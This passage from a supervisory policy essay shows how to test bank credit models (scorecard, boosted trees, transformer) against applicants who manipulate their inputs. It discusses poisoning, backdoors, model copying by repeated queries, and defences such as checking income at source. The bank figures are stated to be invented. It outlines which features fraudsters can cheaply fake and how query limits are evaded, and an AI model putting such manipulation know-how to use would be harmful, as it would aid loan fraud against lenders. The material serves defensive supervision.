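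Regulators could name the attacks without prescribing a test, as the OCC did for generative AI. This would avoid outdated tests and, because a short scorecard is easy to check, add little cost for a lender that uses one. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on model risk management and banks' use of AI, so both sides will have a chance to argue over such a list.

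## Tests and defences a supervisor can ask for

None of the rules in the European Union, the United States, Britain or Singapore prescribes an attack test for credit models, and their legal force differs widely. A supervisor can still ask a bank to run one. The examination below shows one way to test a scorecard, a boosted-tree model and a tabular transformer used to assess the same car loans. All figures for the bank, including its costs and attack results, are invented.

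The bank has records of 10,000 past loans of €8,000 each. A thousand of the borrowers defaulted, and each default cost the bank €4,800. Every model would have refused 1,800 of the 9,000 borrowers who repaid, so the examiner can compare the models on defaulters alone.

### Which features an applicant can move, and at what price

The examiner starts by asking where each input comes from and how the bank checks it.

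| Feature | Source | How an applicant could move it | Assumed cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Form, with few payslip checks | Overstate it | €15 per €1,000 |
| Card utilisation | Credit bureau, latest month | Shift the debt elsewhere for a month | €5 per percentage point |
| Repayments as a share of income | The bank's own calculation | Only through income or loan size | None of its own |
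| Past arrears | Credit bureau, five years | Not before applying | – |

Prices allow the attacker's budget to be set in euros, which means more than a distance between two sets of numbers. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudster who switches from an Android phone to an iPhone. There is no natural distance between the two phones, but switching has a price. They assume that an attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches some minimum profit, so the budget is the gain minus that profit. If the next-cheapest lender would charge the applicant €120 more in interest, and she wants to come out at least €20 ahead, her budget is €100.

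Kireev and colleagues point out that the bank needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays €5 a point also withstands one who pays €8. When in doubt, the examiner should therefore use the lower estimate.

A fraudster who never intends to repay gains up to €8,000, so the examiner needs a second run in which the attacker's budget is much larger and grows with the loan. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, defences that treat all attacks as equally important could leave a model weaker against attackers who pick the most valuable cases. Defences built against profit-seeking attackers did well both against them and against attackers who do not choose cases by value.

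### The attack on each model

The toy scorecard approves applicants at a score of 1.0. Cutting utilisation is the cheapest way to raise the score, and €100 pays for a 20-point cut, which adds 0.40. A refused applicant with a score of 0.6 and at least 20 points of utilisation to cut can therefore get approved for €100. The bank can count such applicants with a database query. Even if the scorecard sorted each feature into eight bands, the bank would have only 64 combinations to price, so the result would still be exact.

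For the boosted trees, the examiner needs to know, for each refusal, whether any feasible change would turn it into an approval. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to tell refused people what they could change. It ran an exact solver for 35,009 refused people on models of 100 trees. The solver finished within 20 seconds for all but one person, and typically took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds each. At that speed, the bank could check the 680 defaulters its trees refuse in 10 to 46 minutes.

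The bank can run a fast search first and use the solver only for the people for whom the search finds nothing. On models trained by Hossain and colleagues, the search found an affordable change for 77% of refused people and the solver for 79%. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness, so the bank should not save time by testing only applicants near the cut-off. It also found that models with shallower trees tended to be more robust at similar accuracy.

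The solver can fail on larger models. The methods in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* give a guaranteed minimum change hundreds of times faster, although a bank would probably have to adapt them to a budget in euros. If the trees are monotone, the examiner can score one application with utilisation 20 points lower and income €6,667 higher. Those two changes together are more than €100 can buy, so the result gives a safe upper limit on the effect of a €100 attack.

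The examiner attacks the transformer with the gradient and genetic searches that the Luxembourg team used on Lending Club loans. These searches can find changes to an application that alter the decision, but cannot prove that none exist. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary reference that the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2, formal proofs for neural networks still need a lot of computation, scale poorly and can handle only some operations. Randomised smoothing scores many noisy copies of an application and takes the most common answer. It guarantees the decision only for some applications, and only for changes within a certain distance, which is not easy to convert into euros.

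| Invented results | Scorecard | Boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused, no attack | 600 | 680 | 690 |
| Of these, able to get in for €100 | 180 | 310–330 | At least 390 |
| Accuracy, no attack | 78.0% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 76.2% | 75.5–75.7% | 72.0–75.0% |
| Loss from defaults, no attack | €1.92m | €1.54m | €1.49m |
| Extra loss if a quarter of those able to cheat do so | €216,000 | €372,000–396,000 | At least €468,000 |
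| Status of the attack figures | Exact | Exact except for 20 people | Minimum damage only |

Only defaulters cheat in this test, so each model still correctly accepts 7,200 good borrowers. The scorecard also still refuses 420 defaulters, so it makes 7,620 correct decisions out of 10,000, or 76.2%. The transformer's 72.0% is the lowest accuracy possible in this test, because it now accepts every defaulter it had refused before.

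### Setting a threshold for action

Suppose the supervisor and the bank agree that attacks may add at most €300,000 to yearly losses, and that 10,000 people apply each year. The scorecard passes and the other two fail. But if a quarter of the defaulters who are able to cheat do so, the trees lose €204,000 to €228,000 less in total than the scorecard, because they refuse more defaulters when nobody cheats. The scorecard becomes cheaper only once 53% to 62% of them cheat. A limit on attack losses should therefore require the bank to fix the weakness, but not force it to change models.

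The case for using the transformer is weaker. The transformer refuses ten more defaulters than the trees, which saves €48,000, but that saving is gone once 17% of the defaulters who are able to cheat do so.

The bank can make two features harder to manipulate without changing the model type. If it averages utilisation over 12 months, an applicant has to keep her debt elsewhere for a whole year, which costs €60 a point instead of €5. If it reads income from salary payments into her account, she can no longer overstate it on the form. With €100, she can now lower her utilisation by less than two points, or 0.03 on the scorecard. The examiner then repeats the attack, assuming the models otherwise stay the same.

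| Invented results after both fixes | Scorecard | Boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused defaulters able to get in for €100 | 15 | 90–100 | At least 110 |
| Extra loss if a quarter of them do so | €18,000 | €108,000–120,000 | At least €132,000 |

The transformer's true figure could be as high as €828,000 if every refused defaulter could get approved. An examiner could allow for this by halving the limit to €150,000 for any model without a proof, and the transformer would just meet that limit. Halving is a judgement with no theoretical basis. The bank should also repeat the test when better attacks appear, since only a newer attack exposed the weakness of the network RLN.

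Some flipped decisions are not defects. Chandra and colleagues tested a boosted model, unrelated to credit, on 2,200 inputs and found that small changes could flip the answer for 258 of them. In 35 of these cases, similar training examples had different outcomes, so the flip had some basis in the data. In 137, similar examples had the same outcome, and in 86 there were no similar examples to compare. A bank could sort its own flipped decisions the same way and show the unexplained ones to loan officers. After-the-fact explanations of a model's decisions can mislead an examiner and do not replace these tests.

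### Do attacks do more harm in a recession?

More people need credit in a recession, so a supervisor might want a stricter limit for bad years. The only paper that measures how economic stress changes the damage from an attack is too weak to use. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods according to stock market volatility, trained a boosted model on each, and applied the same attack to both. The AUC fell by 0.045 in the calm period and 0.088 in the stressed one, so the paper's headline claim is that stress nearly doubles the damage.

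Both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, but the Luxembourg models reached only about 0.72 on loans from the same lender. The data behind the perfect scores therefore probably contained a column that reveals the outcome. Other measures give the opposite result, since accuracy and expected loss both worsened more in the calm period. The expected loss is also the model's own prediction, so it rises when an attack makes good borrowers look risky and would fall if defaulters tricked the model into approving them.

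Baviskar reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of loans in the calm period missed only 2.9% of defaulters. This cannot be right as described, because 17.4% of the loans in that period defaulted, so flagging 10% of them must miss at least 42% of the defaulters. A supervisor can reasonably ask a bank to repeat its attack test on loans from a bad year, but has no basis for doubling the result.

### Checking income and accounts at source

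In an example built to show the mechanism, the two fixes cut the scorecard's attack losses by 92% and the trees' by about 70%. Evidence from real attacks suggests that simple methods also deserve attention. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing-website detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped or blurred images, for example, rather than computing an optimal change.

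Checking at source has limits too. A fraud ring can set up a company that pays each member a false salary and gets the money back. Self-employed people may have no regular salary to check, and some applicants will not give access to their accounts. The bank can ask them for other evidence, but fraudsters can use the same exceptions to avoid the check.

The checks matter even more if a lender makes it easier for refused applicants to reverse its model's decision. On data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, Hossain and colleagues' search found a manageable change that would reverse the decision for 9% of the people refused by an XGBoost model. Their own training method raised this to 91%, while accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 71.9%. This helps people who really improve their finances, but if the bank cannot tell real changes from faked ones, it also lets more people get approved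 by lying.

### Query limits and logs

A bank can limit how many applications a broker or device may submit, and log each one with its answer. Copying a 28-feature scorecard takes 29 exact scores or about 1,450 yes-or-no decisions. With a limit of 50 applications a month, a broker who sees only decisions would need 29 months, by which time the bank may have refitted the model. If the bank returns exact scores, the same broker needs less than a month, so the limit works only if the bank also controls what each answer contains.

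Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries. The fraudster in Kenya with 30 SIM cards did something similar. Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but does not stop attackers from copying the model. A log is still useful after an attack, because the bank can search it for the test applications that came before a wave of defaults.

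### Data origin, signed files and backdoor tests

For each past loan, a bank can record who brought it in, when it set the repayment label, and who changed the record later. These records would expose an employee who relabels 50 old defaults as repaid, but not the ring with the 60 boat loans, whose payments were real. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for defences against poisoning aimed at one subgroup, such as boat buyers with nearly full credit cards. Once the defaults start, though, the records of who brought in each loan help the bank find the 60 loans, delete them from the training data and refit the model.

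Signing protects the finished model file. The bank computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the server that makes decisions loads only files with a matching signature. An intruder would then need the key to swap the model unnoticed. The signature shows only that the file is the one the bank approved, so a model that contained a backdoor when it was approved would pass. An employee could check a scorecard with 23 weights against a printed copy.

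The examiner can also ask how the bank looked for backdoors. The bank can refit a scorecard's weights if it trusts the data. For boosted trees, it can list the small leaves whose risk differs most from a scorecard's estimate, such as the boat loans that the trees put at 5% and the scorecard at 16%. No test can rule out a backdoor in the transformer. Without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data, and one detection method requires training thousands of models for comparison. Most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues review were designed for image networks with a fixed trigger. A bank can reduce the risk more by training the network itself, with data and software it has checked.

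### A simple model in reserve

If the bank keeps its scorecard running alongside the trees, it can switch to the scorecard as soon as it discovers an attack. In the example, ordinary defaults cost the bank €384,000 a year more with the scorecard than with the trees, or €32,000 a month. Switching pays off in any month when attacks cost the bank at least €32,000 more with the trees than they would with the scorecard.

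A reserve model is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the main one. A scorecard that uses the same false incomes will approve many of the same dishonest applicants, and one fitted to the same poisoned records will have at least part of the same problem. The bank should therefore keep a reserve fitted to older data, calculate its features separately, and practise switching to it. Adversarial training cannot replace a reserve, since it made some of the Lending Club networks much more robust but ruined others.

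### Clusters of near-identical applications

Attackers who find a weak spot tend to use it repeatedly, so the bank can look for unusual clusters of applications. Suppose the trees have a threshold at a utilisation of 0.58. If applicants were spread evenly, about 17 of the 833 who apply each month would fall between 0.56 and 0.58. Chance alone would rarely take this above 30, so 45 in a month would be worth investigating. The bank can also look for unusually large groups of applicants who share an employer, a device or the wording of a loan description.

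Vassilev and colleagues describe a real poisoning case in which attackers sent similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects malicious software, so that it would misclassify that family. But a group of similar loan applications can also have an innocent cause, such as a car dealer's promotion, and careful attackers can vary their entries. A single altered application is much harder to find. According to the NIST reference, detecting altered inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly, so monitoring cannot make up for a fragile model.

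### Complexity or consequences?

The American guidance of April 2026 and Britain's model risk principles ask for more scrutiny of complex models. The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents puts more weight on the consequences of a failure, regardless of the technology. The worked example gives some support to both approaches.

The best argument for testing complex models more heavily is that banks are less certain of their worst-case losses. A database query found the scorecard's worst case, the trees needed a solver, and the transformer's true loss could have been six times what the attack found. Scaling tests this way also spares a small lender with a short scorecard the cost of a method it does not need.

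The best argument for looking at consequences is that losses depend on how much money the model controls and how easily people can give it false information. Two changes to the input data, neither specific to a model type, reduced the losses of all three models. A rule based on model families would be too lenient on a scorecard that grants loans automatically on unchecked incomes. It would also start arguments about which models count as complex, as the EU dispute over logistic regression has shown.

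Small lenders would pay different amounts under a rule based on model complexity and a rule based on consequences. A lender with 400 applications a year and the same mix of borrowers would save €15,360 a year in ordinary defaults by using boosted trees instead of a scorecard. If a yearly attack test for complex models cost €20,000, the test would cost more than the saving, and the lender would stay with the scorecard. A rule based on consequences could exempt the lender because it lends only about €2.4 million a year. But if supervisors put every automatic credit decision in the top tier, the lender would pay for the test with either model. With the scorecard, the test would guard against attack losses of €8,640 a year. A refusal matters as much to an applicant at a small lender as at a large one, so portfolio size cannot be the only measure of consequences.

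A vendor could spread the cost by running the attack once for all its customers. Each lender would still have to list its own checks and prices, because the same model is easier to fool at a lender that does not verify income. Monitoring is also weaker at a small lender, where the cluster that stood out as 45 applications instead of 17 would appear as about two a month instead of one.

A supervisor can combine the two approaches, using the amount at stake for the bank and for applicants to decide whether to examine a model, and the model's complexity to decide what evidence is sufficient. Every lender would list its model's mutable features and check at source those that are easiest to change. Only lenders whose models cannot be calculated by hand would also pay for solvers and attack searches.
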